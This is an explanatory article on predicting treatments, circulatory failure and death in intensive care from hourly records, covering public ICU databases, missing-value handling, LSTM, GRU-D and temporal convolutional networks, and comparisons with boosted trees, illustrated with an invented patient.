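# Predicting treatment and deterioration in intensive care with recurrent and convolutional networks, and how the models fare at other hospitals

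## Intensive care records and the databases built from them

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for people whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs are failing or could fail within hours. Some arrive from the emergency department with pneumonia or with sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Others come straight from surgery and stay one night. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes 73,181 ICU stays at one Boston hospital. The mean age was about 65, and in 11.6% of the stays the patient died in hospital.

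Intensive care staff measure their patients far more often than staff on an ordinary ward do, and most of the measurements are stored on a computer. Researchers have used these records to train neural networks that predict, some hours ahead, that a patient will need a certain treatment, have an organ fail or die. They hope to alert staff while there is still time to act. Most of these models were trained on past records from a single hospital, so even if a model was accurate on those records, it is unclear whether staff elsewhere can trust its alerts.

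### What staff measure and what they give

Sensors continuously measure the patient's heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure, and send the readings to a bedside monitor. Oxygen saturation is the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, and is usually measured through a fingertip. Blood pressure is often measured through a thin tube in an artery. Doctors mostly use the mean arterial pressure, which is the average over the whole heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

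Laboratory values depend on somebody deciding to draw blood. A patient who worries the staff may have several tests in a day for lactate, which tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen, while a stable patient may have none. Creatinine, also measured in blood, is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, so a rising level suggests that the kidneys are failing.

Much of intensive care consists of supporting a failing organ until it recovers. In mechanical ventilation, a machine pushes oxygen-enriched air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone, usually through a tube in the windpipe. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, are drugs infused continuously into a vein to raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. A fluid bolus is a quick infusion, perhaps half a litre of salt solution, that adds fluid to the circulation so that the heart has more to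 pump. Ventilators can injure the lungs, vasopressors can deprive the fingers and gut of blood, and excess fluid can collect in the lungs, so an alert that made staff start these treatments too readily could harm patients.

### A stay as a table

Mrs Keller, an invented patient, is 67 and comes to the ICU with pneumonia. These are the records from her first six hours, with a blank wherever there is no entry for that hour.

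| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 104 | 106 | 110 | 116 | 109 | 113 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 76 | 73 | 69 | 63 | 70 | 66 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 91 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.6 | | | | 38.9 | |
| Lactate (mmol/l) | 1.7 | | | | 2.4 | |
| Creatinine (mg/dl) | 1.3 | | | | | |
| White cells (billion/l) | 16.1 | | | | | |
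| Platelets (billion/l) | 210 | | | | | |
| Bilirubin (mg/dl) | | | | | | |
| Fluid bolus (ml) | | | | 500 | | |
| Norepinephrine (µg/min) | | | | | | |
| Oxygen from ventilator (%) | | | | | | |

In hour 4 the patient's mean arterial pressure drops to 63 mmHg. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) counts anything under 65 as low. Her doctor apparently also considers it low and gives her 500 ml of fluid. The pressure recovers, then starts to fall again. The doctors start norepinephrine in hour 14, and a useful model would have flagged her at the end of hour 6.

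In this short table, 46 of the 72 cells are blank. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Burger, Sergeev and colleagues, 2024) lists 141 variables. Most of the additional variables are laboratory values and drugs, whose rows go longest without an entry.

A blank means different things for different variables. A blank for norepinephrine almost certainly means that she received none, so it can be filled with a zero, but a blank for bilirubin means that nobody measured it, so the true value is unknown. For lactate, researchers usually carry the last result forward, which puts 1.7 into hours 2, 3 and 4, although the real level may already have been rising. If there is no earlier result, they often use a typical value from other patients.

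Filling the gaps hides when staff actually took measurements. The second lactate test came just after the pressure fell, presumably because the fall had alarmed someone, and that hint is lost once every cell holds a number. The observation pattern, meaning when and how often staff measured things, partly reflects what the doctors suspected. Johnson and colleagues plot the stay of a real patient who came in after a cardiac arrest, and the temperature readings cluster at the start because staff were deliberately controlling the temperature then. Londschien and colleagues keep part of the pattern by giving their models, next to each value, the fraction of recent hours that had a reading. Burger and colleagues also offer their data as a list of times, variables and values, which needs no filling.

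Building such a table for several hospitals is slow because each hospital uses its own labels. In the nine sources that Burger and colleagues merged, norepinephrine alone has 64 separate entries. They left out one database's prescriptions table because a prescription shows that a doctor ordered a drug, not that a nurse gave it. That difference is important for a model meant to predict when a treatment starts.

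### The public databases

Hospitals rarely share intensive care records with outsiders. A handful have released them with names removed, mostly through PhysioNet, a repository for medical data. Researchers must typically take a course on research with human data and sign an agreement before downloading the records.

| Database | Place | Years | ICU stays | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Boston, US | 2001–2012 | 61,532 | 1 |
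| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | Boston, US | 2008–2022 | 94,458 | 1 |
| eICU | across the US | 2014–2015 | 200,859 | 208 |
| NWICU | Chicago area, US | 2020–2022 | 28,150 | 12 |
| HiRID | Bern, Switzerland | 2008–2016 | 33,905 | 1 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Amsterdam, Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 23,106 | 1 |
| SICdb | Salzburg, Austria | 2013–2021 | 27,386 | 1 |
| PIC (children) | Zhejiang, China | 2010–2018 | 13,941 | 1 |
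| Zigong (infections) | Zigong, China | 2019–2020 | 2,790 | 1 |

The MIMIC-IV count comes from Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), who give it in *MIMIC-IV* with the current release. The NWICU count comes from Londschien and colleagues, and those for MIMIC-III, HiRID and Zigong come from Burger and colleagues. Individual papers usually work with fewer stays because each group drops those it considers too short or too sparse. For example, Burger and colleagues require more than four hours in the unit and no gap of 48 hours or longer between measurements, which leaves 183,695 of the eICU stays.

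Both MIMIC databases come from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and their years overlap. A model trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV has therefore not been tested at another hospital, and some of the test patients may also be in its training data. Londschien and colleagues avoid the overlap by using only the part of MIMIC-III that the hospital recorded with an older computer system, up to 2008.

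eICU is the one with real breadth. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, drew it from a telehealth programme that the company Philips runs for hospitals across the United States. Its 208 hospitals are therefore users of one commercial service and not a random sample of American hospitals. HiRID has the opposite strength, with a single hospital but an entry every two minutes.

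The databases also differ in the patients they cover. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues found in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* that 72% of the Amsterdam admissions with a known type were surgical, while 79% of those in eICU were medical. The PIC database covers children, with an average age of under one year, and all patients in the Zigong data had a suspected infection.

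Few intensive care databases are public. *Sharing is caring* (Jagesar, Dam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 882 publications and found seven public ICU databases of adult patients. In May 2026, *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)* (Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues, 2026) released the records of 30,599 adults from one Brazilian hospital. Privacy is a major reason there are so few. In *A guide to sharing open healthcare data*, experts from four openly shared databases named ethical and legal matters as the hardest part of sharing records.

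Because open databases are scarce, much of the research relies on the same few. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, collected 1,307 clinical studies built on these databases up to August 2022. About nine in ten used a single database, and 905 used MIMIC-III. Much of what the field believes about predicting deterioration therefore rests on patients from one Boston hospital, many of them treated before 2012. Death was the main outcome in 67% of the studies, probably in part because it is the one event that hospitals record in much the same way. Only 92 of the 2,063 articles screened for the review focused on external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a hospital that took no part in its training. Rodemund, Wernly and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Big Data in Critical Care*, which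 describes the Salzburg database, add that repeatedly using the same few datasets raises the risk of selection bias.

Privacy measures also limit what researchers can do with the records. The MIMIC-IV team shifted each patient's dates by a random number of days and published only a three-year range for the true date. This would leave the hours within Mrs Keller's stay unchanged, but nobody outside the hospital can work out which patients were in the unit at the same time, or train a model on data from 2012 and test it on data from 2013.

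### Splitting the patients and scoring the ranking

A network with enough adjustable numbers can fit the records it learned from almost perfectly and still be useless for anyone new. Researchers therefore divide the patients into three groups before they begin. The network adjusts itself on the training set. The researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of it, for example to decide when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end and report the accuracy on that. (The validation set normally comes from the same hospital as the rest, so despite the name it has nothing to do with external validation.)

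The data have to be split into training and test sets by patient. If Mrs Keller's hour 5 were in the training set and her hour 6 in the test set, the network could do well on hour 6 because it had learned her combination of age, platelets and creatinine. Splitting by stay is better, but the same patient can still appear in both sets. The 94,458 stays in MIMIC-IV belong to 65,366 people, and the database counts a return to the ICU as a new stay even if the patient had only left for a planned procedure. HiRID, as Rockenschaub and colleagues note, has identifiers for stays but not for patients, so there is no way to tell whether a returning patient is in both sets.

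Test data can also leak into the design of models. When hundreds of teams work on the same database and read each other's results, their design choices gradually adapt to its patients, including those in the test sets. Checking for this may be one use for the 15,748 patients whom the MIMIC-IV team removed from the public release in November 2022 and kept as an internal test set.

Researchers then usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Kallout and colleagues found it in 436 of the 594 prediction studies in their review. The curve plots the share of true cases a model flags against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging is lowered. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a random case with the event above a random case without it. Suppose a model gives six patients these risks of needing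 a vasopressor later in the day.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Vasopressor started? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | yes |
| B | 0.64 | no |
| Mrs Keller | 0.52 | yes |
| C | 0.30 | no |
| D | 0.11 | no |
| E | 0.05 | no |

Two patients received the drug and four did not, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. Patient A ranks above all four patients who did not receive it. Mrs Keller ranks above three of them and below B. Seven of the eight pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

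The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks. Dividing every risk in the table by ten would leave it at 0.875, although Mrs Keller's risk would fall to 5%, so a model also needs other measures of accuracy before anyone uses it to set an alarm.

The median in the studies that Kallout and colleagues reviewed was 0.840, which means roughly one pair in six was ordered wrongly. *Standardized Multicenter Critical Care Database Integrating Minute-Level Vital Signs*, which describes a newer collection from 12 hospitals, suggests how much accuracy is lost by using an hourly table. Predictions of low blood pressure one to two hours ahead reached 0.942 with a pressure reading every minute and 0.901 with one reading an hour, or about 6 and 10 wrongly ordered pairs in a hundred. Minutes plausibly matter for this task, and predictions further ahead may lose less from hourly readings.

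A test set drawn from Boston contains patients from the same wards as the training set, treated by the same doctors with the same habits about when to measure lactate. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that training a model this way relies on the unstated assumption that future patients will come from a hospital just like the first. Salzburg may treat other kinds of patients, measure them on a different schedule and start norepinephrine sooner or later than Boston does. These are all forms of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Testing on Boston records, however they are divided, cannot show whether the model would still rank Mrs Keller above patient C in Salzburg, or whether an alert at the end of hour 6 would have helped her.

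## Recurrent and convolutional networks for hourly records

Many prediction methods need the same number of inputs for every patient, but some patients stay in the ICU for a day and others for months. Researchers therefore often summarise each row of the table, for instance by its lowest, highest and average value. For Mrs Keller's blood pressure these are 63, 76 and 69.5. A patient with the same six values in reverse order, ending at 76, would get the same three numbers, although she would probably be recovering. Recurrent and convolutional networks process the hours in order, so they can in principle distinguish the two patients.

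Both kinds of network repeat one step many times. They multiply each input by an adjustable number called a weight, add up the results and pass the sum through a fixed curve. The sigmoid curve, written σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the tanh curve into one between −1 and 1. The last step usually uses the sigmoid so that its output can be read as a risk.

The weights start random. During training, a program compares the predicted risks with what happened to the patients and calculates, for every weight, how much a small change would have reduced the error. These numbers make up the gradient. The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error and repeats this with other patients, often many thousands of times.

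### Carrying a summary from hour to hour

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it once per hour. In the plain version the update is

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the column of the table for hour t, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous hour, W and U are grids of weights, and b is a list of constants. The network uses the same W, U and b in every hour, so it can process a stay of any length. After hour 6, the hidden state for Mrs Keller depends on all six columns, and a final sigmoid step turns that state into a risk.

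In practice, plain recurrent networks lose information from earlier hours. The drop in her pressure in hour 4 can affect a later prediction only by passing through every hidden state in between. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and each update passes on half of any change in the previous value. By hour 13, the last full hour before the norepinephrine, nine updates have reduced the effect of the drop to 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, of its original size. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, so training hardly adjusts the weights that would make use of the drop. If each step multiplied the gradient by 1.5 instead, it would grow about 38-fold over the nine hours, and training could become unstable. These problems are known as vanishing and exploding gradients. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018)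 describe them as a major issue for recurrent networks and the reason researchers developed the LSTM and the GRU.

The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a separate memory. Three gates, each a number between 0 and 1, control what stays in the memory, what enters it and what leaves it. Lipton, Elkan and colleagues (2015) used this form of the LSTM for patients in intensive care in *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks*.

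| Part | Equation |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(Wf xₜ + Uf hₜ₋₁ + bf) |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(Wi xₜ + Ui hₜ₋₁ + bi) |
| Candidate | gₜ = tanh(Wg xₜ + Ug hₜ₋₁ + bg) |
| Memory | sₜ = fₜ × sₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(Wo xₜ + Uo hₜ₋₁ + bo) |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ × tanh(sₜ) |

A network has many memory cells, each with its own gates. Suppose training has made one cell respond to recent low blood pressure, and its memory is 0.10 after Mrs Keller's third hour. The next three hours might look like this.

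| | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 63 | 70 | 66 |
| Forget gate | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Input gate | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Candidate | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Memory | 0.81 | 0.75 | 1.01 |

In hour 4 the input gate opens and the memory jumps to 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.81. In hour 5 the fluid has brought the pressure back to 70, which looks fairly harmless on its own, but the forget gate keeps most of the memory. The new fall in hour 6 raises the memory to 1.01. With an output gate of 0.90, the cell contributes 0.90 × tanh(1.01), or about 0.69, to the hidden state. The output gate might close once norepinephrine is running, because its start no longer needs to be predicted. The forget gate might drop after a day of steady pressure and clear the cell.

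If the forget gate stayed at 0.95 and nothing new came in, 63% of the memory would remain after nine hours, against 0.2% in the plain network above. (The example is tidier than real networks. Nobody assigns a meaning to a cell, and most cells in a trained network probably respond to a mixture of things.)

The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler form with no separate memory. It has an update gate z and a reset gate r, both calculated in the same way as the LSTM's gates. The reset gate decides how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate, c:

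cₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U(rₜ × hₜ₋₁) + b)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × cₜ

If a GRU's update gate is 0.2, the new hidden state is 80% old state and 20% candidate. A GRU therefore has to give up some of the old state to take in anything new, whereas an LSTM cell can keep all of its memory and add a full new contribution. But a GRU needs fewer adjustable numbers. For the 12 rows of Mrs Keller's table and 64 cells, a GRU layer has 14,784 and an LSTM layer has 19,712.

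### Letting old values fade

All of these equations expect a number in every cell of the table, and 46 of Mrs Keller's 72 are blank. Carrying the last value forward treats an old reading as if it were new. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, proposed a GRU that gradually replaces an old reading with the average for that variable. They called it GRU-D, with the D for decay. For a variable that has no reading in the current hour, the input is

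input = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average

where the decay weight γ depends on δ, the time since the last reading:

γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b))

Training fits w and b separately for each variable. If a patient's last heart rate was 120, the average in the training data is 85 and γ has fallen to 0.5, the network receives 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 85 = 102.5. With w = 0.1 per hour and b = 0, γ would reach 0.5 after about 7 hours, and the input would be about 94 after 14 hours.

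Che and colleagues argue that the body tends to return its variables to normal levels, and that an old reading matters less as time passes. Both assumptions are reasonable, although a patient with an untreated infection may well still have a heart rate of 120 seven hours later. In the trained model, γ hardly changed with time for most variables and fell steeply for only a few, including temperature, breathing rate and the acidity of arterial blood.

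GRU-D also shrinks the hidden state when readings are missing, and it feeds the gates a row of ones and zeros that marks which values staff measured that hour. The model therefore uses the pattern of measurements as well as their values. Che and colleagues had found that how often a variable was missing in MIMIC-III correlated with whether the patient died.

They tested the model on 19,714 MIMIC-III admissions, using the first 48 hours to predict death later in the hospital stay. For comparison they included a random forest, which averages many decision trees. (A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pressure is below 65.)

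| Model | How it handles blanks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | last value plus markers | 0.772 |
| Random forest | last value plus markers | 0.829 |
| GRU | average | 0.819 |
| GRU | last value | 0.825 |
| GRU | average plus markers and time since last reading | 0.838 |
| GRU-D | decay plus markers | 0.853 |

A GRU with missing values filled in the ordinary way did slightly worse than the random forest. Only the versions that were also given information about when staff took measurements did better than the forest. GRU-D was as accurate with 36 hours of data as the forest was with 48, which could matter on a ward.

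An experiment on recordings of hand gestures helps to separate the two effects. Che and colleagues deleted values from complete data in four ways, removing the same share each time but varying how strongly the gaps were linked to the correct answer. GRU-D performed best in all four cases. The GRU with markers did well when the link was strong and badly when it was weak. Both models may therefore depend partly on when Boston staff order tests, and could lose some of their benefit at a hospital with different testing habits.

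### Sliding filters along the hours

A convolutional network slides small learned filters along the time axis to detect short patterns, without keeping a running summary. For example, a filter three hours wide with weights 1, 0 and −1, from the oldest hour to the newest, subtracts the current pressure from the pressure two hours earlier.

| | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
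| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 69 | 63 | 70 | 66 |
| Filter output | 7 | 10 | −1 | −3 |

The output is highest in hour 4, after the pressure fell by 10 mmHg in two hours. The network applies the same three weights at every hour, so the filter would respond the same way to the same fall in hour 40. The network then usually sets negative outputs to zero. It learns the weights during training, and each filter covers all the rows together, so a filter might respond to a falling pressure combined with a rising heart rate.

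*ISeeU* (2019) describes a convolutional network for predicting death, similar to one that Suresh and colleagues had built to predict treatments. It applies filters 3, 6 and 12 hours wide, side by side, to the first 48 hours of records for 22,413 patients in MIMIC-III. About 8% of the hourly heart rates and 98% of the hourly bilirubin values were missing before the gaps were filled. For a measurement like bilirubin, a three-hour filter mostly covers three copies of the same filled-in number, so the wider filters are probably more useful there.

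The *ISeeU* network filled some gaps backwards, using later readings for earlier hours. This is harmless if the prediction is made after all 48 hours, but it would be a serious mistake for an alert at the end of hour 6, because the model would learn from values not yet available at the bedside. Lipton and colleagues filled their data in the same way and warn that this is unsuitable for forecasting. A filter centred on the current hour has the same problem, since one of its weights applies to the next hour.

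The temporal convolutional network (TCN) avoids this with causal filters, which use only the current hour and earlier ones. Hours before admission have no data and count as zeros. Bai and colleagues gave the design its common generic form. The network must still cover enough past hours, and five layers of ordinary three-hour filters, each layer reading the output of the one below, cover only 11. Covering 63 hours would take 31 layers.

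Dilation makes the reach grow much faster by leaving gaps between the hours that a filter reads. The lowest layer reads hours t, t−1 and t−2. The next layer reads the outputs for t, t−2 and t−4, then comes t, t−4 and t−8, and so on, with the spacing doubling each time. With filter width k, a layer with spacing d extends the reach by (k − 1)d hours. The spacings 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(L−1) add up to 2^L − 1, so L layers reach

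1 + (k − 1)(2^L − 1) hours.

For k = 3 and L = 5 this is 1 + 2 × 31 = 63 hours. Three layers would cover 15 hours, enough to include everything before Mrs Keller's norepinephrine. Bai and colleagues put two filters with the same spacing in each level of their network, so five levels cover 125 hours. They also add each level's input to its output, so that a level only has to learn a correction, which makes deep networks easier to train.

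A TCN can process all the hours of a training stay at once, while a recurrent network must finish hour 5 before starting hour 6. The TCN's gradient also passes through a handful of layers instead of dozens of hourly updates, which avoids the forgetting problem of plain recurrent networks. In live use, the recurrent network has a small advantage because it can discard old data and keep only its hidden state. A TCN needs the raw values for every hour within its reach and cannot use anything earlier. For hourly records, these values fill a few dozen columns, which take little storage.

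Bai and colleagues found that the TCN generally beat LSTMs and GRUs on music, text and a set of artificial memory tests. None of those tasks involved patients, and the data had no gaps comparable to those in laboratory records.

### How the designs compare on patients

Lipton and colleagues say they were the first to try LSTMs on this kind of record. They used 13 variables from 10,401 stays in the children's ICU of a Los Angeles hospital, and trained the network to recognise which of 128 common diagnoses the doctors had recorded. The network received data from the whole stay, up to discharge, so it was recognising illnesses rather than forecasting them.

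A basic LSTM reached an AUROC of 0.824, calculated over all diagnoses together. Logistic regression reached 0.829 with 143 hand-made summaries, such as the lowest value and the slope of each variable, and an ordinary network without memory reached 0.855 with the same summaries. The best LSTM reached 0.856, but only when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training (dropout) and trained it to predict the diagnoses after every hour instead of only at the end. An LSTM could therefore learn from raw data roughly what experts had put into the summaries, but not much more. Taking the higher of the LSTM's and the ordinary network's predictions raised the AUROC to 0.864, so the two had apparently learned somewhat different things.

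*Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) introduced a public benchmark based on 42,276 stays from MIMIC-III. Its four tasks are to predict death in hospital, death within the next 24 hours, remaining length of stay, and 25 groups of diagnoses. LSTMs beat linear models on all four, although for death in hospital the advantage was statistically significant for only three of the six LSTM versions. For death within 24 hours, the best LSTM reached an AUROC of 0.91, but it predicted a low risk for a few dying patients in their last hour.

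A linear model adds up a separate contribution from each input. It cannot express that low pressure is more worrying when lactate is high unless someone supplies the combination as an extra input. Decision trees can learn such combinations themselves, but Harutyunyan and colleagues did not include any. Their comparison therefore does not show whether the LSTMs performed better because they retained information from earlier hours or because they were not linear.

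Later studies of temporal convolution did include tree-based models. Bednarski, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal convolutional networks and data rebalancing for clinical length of stay*, used the first 24 hours of data from 23,944 patients in MIMIC-III and kept 5,064 of them for the final test. For death in hospital, the TCN had an AUROC of 0.877, GRU-D 0.873, a random forest 0.864 and logistic regression 0.836. The uncertainty on each was between 0.02 and 0.03, so only logistic regression seems clearly worse. For stays longer than seven days, the random forest had the highest AUROC, at 0.753, compared with 0.744 for GRU-D and 0.735 for the TCN, but these differences were also within the uncertainty.

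The forest performed closer to GRU-D here than in the experiments of Che and colleagues. One reason may be that Bednarski and colleagues gave every model the number of hours since each measurement, along with markers for the gaps. If so, part of GRU-D's earlier advantage came from information that the forest lacked.

In *Learning to predict in-hospital mortality risk in the intensive care unit*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) report a lower AUROC for their TCN (0.837) than for a random forest (0.865) that used only summaries such as the minimum, maximum and average of each variable. They still conclude that the TCN outperformed traditional methods, and prefer it because it flagged 67% of the patients who died, while the forest flagged only 25%. But the TCN also wrongly flagged 17% of the survivors, and the forest under 2%. Lowering the forest's threshold would have raised both of the forest's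 percentages, so the difference probably has more to do with the threshold than with the model.

### Networks against boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees are a stronger competitor to neural networks than random forests are. Both methods combine many decision trees, but gradient boosting builds them one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Gradient-boosted trees train quickly and often do well on tables of mixed measurements. Neural networks are the best choice for ICU records only if they outperform gradient-boosted trees.

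Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, made the comparison on the records from Bern, in steps of five minutes. They predicted once, 24 hours into the stay, whether the patient would die in the ICU. Every five minutes, they predicted whether the circulation or lungs would begin to fail within the next 12 hours. The networks received the full history. One version of the boosted trees received only the current values, with the last reading carried forward, and another also received four summaries of each variable's past: the minimum, the maximum, the average and how often staff had measured it. The benchmark also includes a transformer, a network that compares all time steps with each other directly.

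| Model (AUROC) | Death | Circulatory failure | Respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.654 |
| Boosted trees, current values | 0.888 | 0.912 | 0.693 |
| Boosted trees with summaries | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.708 |
| GRU | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.701 |
| LSTM | 0.903 | 0.899 | 0.682 |
| TCN | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Transformer | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.701 |

The differences are small, but they mostly favour the trees. For circulatory failure, boosted trees without any history beat every network that had the full history. The gap looks larger in the area under the precision-recall curve, where these trees scored 0.389 and the best network, the GRU, scored 0.368. This measure gives more weight to false alerts when an event is rare. The trees also predicted urine output over the next two hours more accurately. For death, the transformer had the highest AUROC, but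 the trees with summaries had a higher precision-recall score.

Yèche and colleagues then shortened the patient history given to the TCN and the transformer. For circulatory failure this made almost no difference. The reason may be that they define it as lactate above 2 mmol/l together with either a mean arterial pressure under 65 mmHg or a drug to support the circulation. A patient whose latest values are close to both limits is at high risk, whatever the earlier values were. For respiratory failure, the TCN became steadily worse as the history got shorter. The transformer improved at first and then also got worse, so very long histories seem to have reduced its performance.

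Long sequences may explain some of the networks' weakness. A week of data has 2,016 five-minute steps but only 168 hourly ones. The GRU was clearly better than the LSTM with five-minute steps, but much of that gap disappeared with hourly steps. The researchers also suspect that sparse measurements and the rarity of some events contributed. They tried a common remedy, giving rare events more weight in training, but it made the yes-or-no predictions worse overall.

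*Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (YAIB, 2023) has a different result. It compares boosted trees with a GRU, an LSTM, a TCN and a transformer on hourly data from Amsterdam, Bern, Boston and the eICU hospitals. The trees and the networks predicted death nearly equally well, but the GRU was clearly better than the trees at predicting acute kidney injury and sepsis.

Neither networks nor boosted trees are therefore generally better on ICU records, and which does better seems to depend on the task. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury partly from a rise in creatinine compared with earlier days, so a model needs to know the patient's starting level. A recurrent network can carry that level forward, while a tree has it only if someone supplies it as an input. Hourly steps may also have helped the networks. For either method, a good result in predicting death is weak evidence of how it will rank on other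 tasks.

YAIB's main finding is that the choice of dataset, the rules for including patients and the preprocessing strongly affect accuracy, often more than the type of model does. Its tests include changing the patient group and the definition of sepsis while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. The mortality studies above are consistent with this finding. Three of them trained both a random forest and a neural network on MIMIC-III, so their data came from the same hospital.

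| Study | Hours of data | Share who died | Random forest | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 48 | 8.7% | 0.829 | 0.853 (GRU-D) |
| Bednarski and colleagues | 24 | 10.6% | 0.864 | 0.877 (TCN) |
| Chen and colleagues | 48 | 15.4% | 0.865 | 0.837 (TCN) |

The random forest's AUROC varies by 0.036 between the studies, which is more than the gap between the forest and the best network within any one study (at most 0.028). The share of patients who died also ranges from 8.7% to 15.4%, although all the patients were in the same Boston hospital. Chen and colleagues left out stays shorter than 48 hours, which removes many patients who recovered quickly, while Bednarski and colleagues kept stays of between 10 hours and 10 days. Comparing AUROCs across studies can therefore be misleading. GRU-D beat the random forest on the patients that Che and colleagues used, even though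 its AUROC (0.853) is lower than the one Chen and colleagues reported for their forest (0.865).

Some recent work reduces this problem by sharing data preparation steps. *PULSE-ICU* (2025), which trains one network for many ICU tasks, takes its core list of variables from YAIB so that the data from Boston, Bern and eICU match. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) also builds on the YAIB software. Its mortality prediction scores were still lower than those in similar studies, and the paper cites differences in preprocessing and patient selection.

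## Predicting a treatment, a deterioration or a death

A model's score also depends on the exact event it has to predict. Mrs Keller's stay includes three kinds of event. Her doctors start norepinephrine in hour 14, which is a clinical action. Her blood pressure falls while her lactate rises, which is a physiological change. Finally, she will either leave the ICU alive or die there. Models for these three targets can share the same inputs and network, but their outputs mean different things.

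To train a model, researchers assign a yes-or-no label to each moment at which the model makes a prediction. The label is yes if the event happens within the prediction window, a fixed number of future hours. Some studies also leave a gap of a few hours between the last input and the start of the window. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) used one label with a gap and one without.

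| Event | Database | Prediction window | Patients with the event | Time points with a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator use | HiRID | 12 hours | 56.5% | 5.6% |
| Circulatory failure | HiRID | 12 hours | 25.6% | 4.3% |
| Death | MIMIC-III | 24 hours | 8.3% | 2.1% |

More than half of the Bern patients spent time on a ventilator, yet few time points are labelled positive. Many patients probably arrived on a ventilator or needed one soon afterwards, which left few hours before ventilation to label.

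### Labels for death

Death is the easiest event to label, but researchers still have to decide which deaths to count, depending on where and when they occur. *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks* (Suresh, Hunt and colleagues, 2017) studied 34,148 Boston patients, of whom 2,180 died in the ICU, 3,211 anywhere in the hospital and 3,557 within 90 days. The Bern database records only deaths in the ICU, according to *ricu* (2021), which describes software for loading ICU databases. A model trained to predict all hospital deaths in Boston therefore can't be tested on the same outcome in Bern.

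The time of the prediction also determines which patients are included. Yèche and colleagues predict death once a patient has been in intensive care for 24 hours, but only 44% of the Bern stays last that long. Their test leaves out everyone who died or went to an ordinary ward on the first day.

Without a gap between the input and the outcome, a model can score well by predicting what the staff already know. *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient who dies at hour 48.5, half an hour after a 48-hour input ends. The last hours of input would probably include desperate attempts at treatment, from which a model could predict the death. Wang and colleagues use the first 24 hours of data and require at least 30 hours of records, so at least six hours separate the input from any death they count.

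### Labels for circulatory failure

Yèche and colleagues define circulatory failure as lactate above 2 mmol/l together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or a drug to support the circulation. The drugs count because they can hide a low pressure. To keep one odd reading from creating an event, they look at the two hours around each time point. The patient is in failure if lactate is high for at least two-thirds of that period, and if the pressure is low or a drug is running for at least two-thirds of it. The two conditions need not hold at the same moments.

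The label is then yes if a patient who is not in failure enters it within 12 hours, and no if the patient does not. A time point has no label if the patient is already in failure, or if there is no heart rate reading within the surrounding 15 minutes, because the patient is then probably disconnected from the monitor. Among the patients with at least one failure, half had their first within 1.9 hours of admission, so for many of them a model has almost no history to use.

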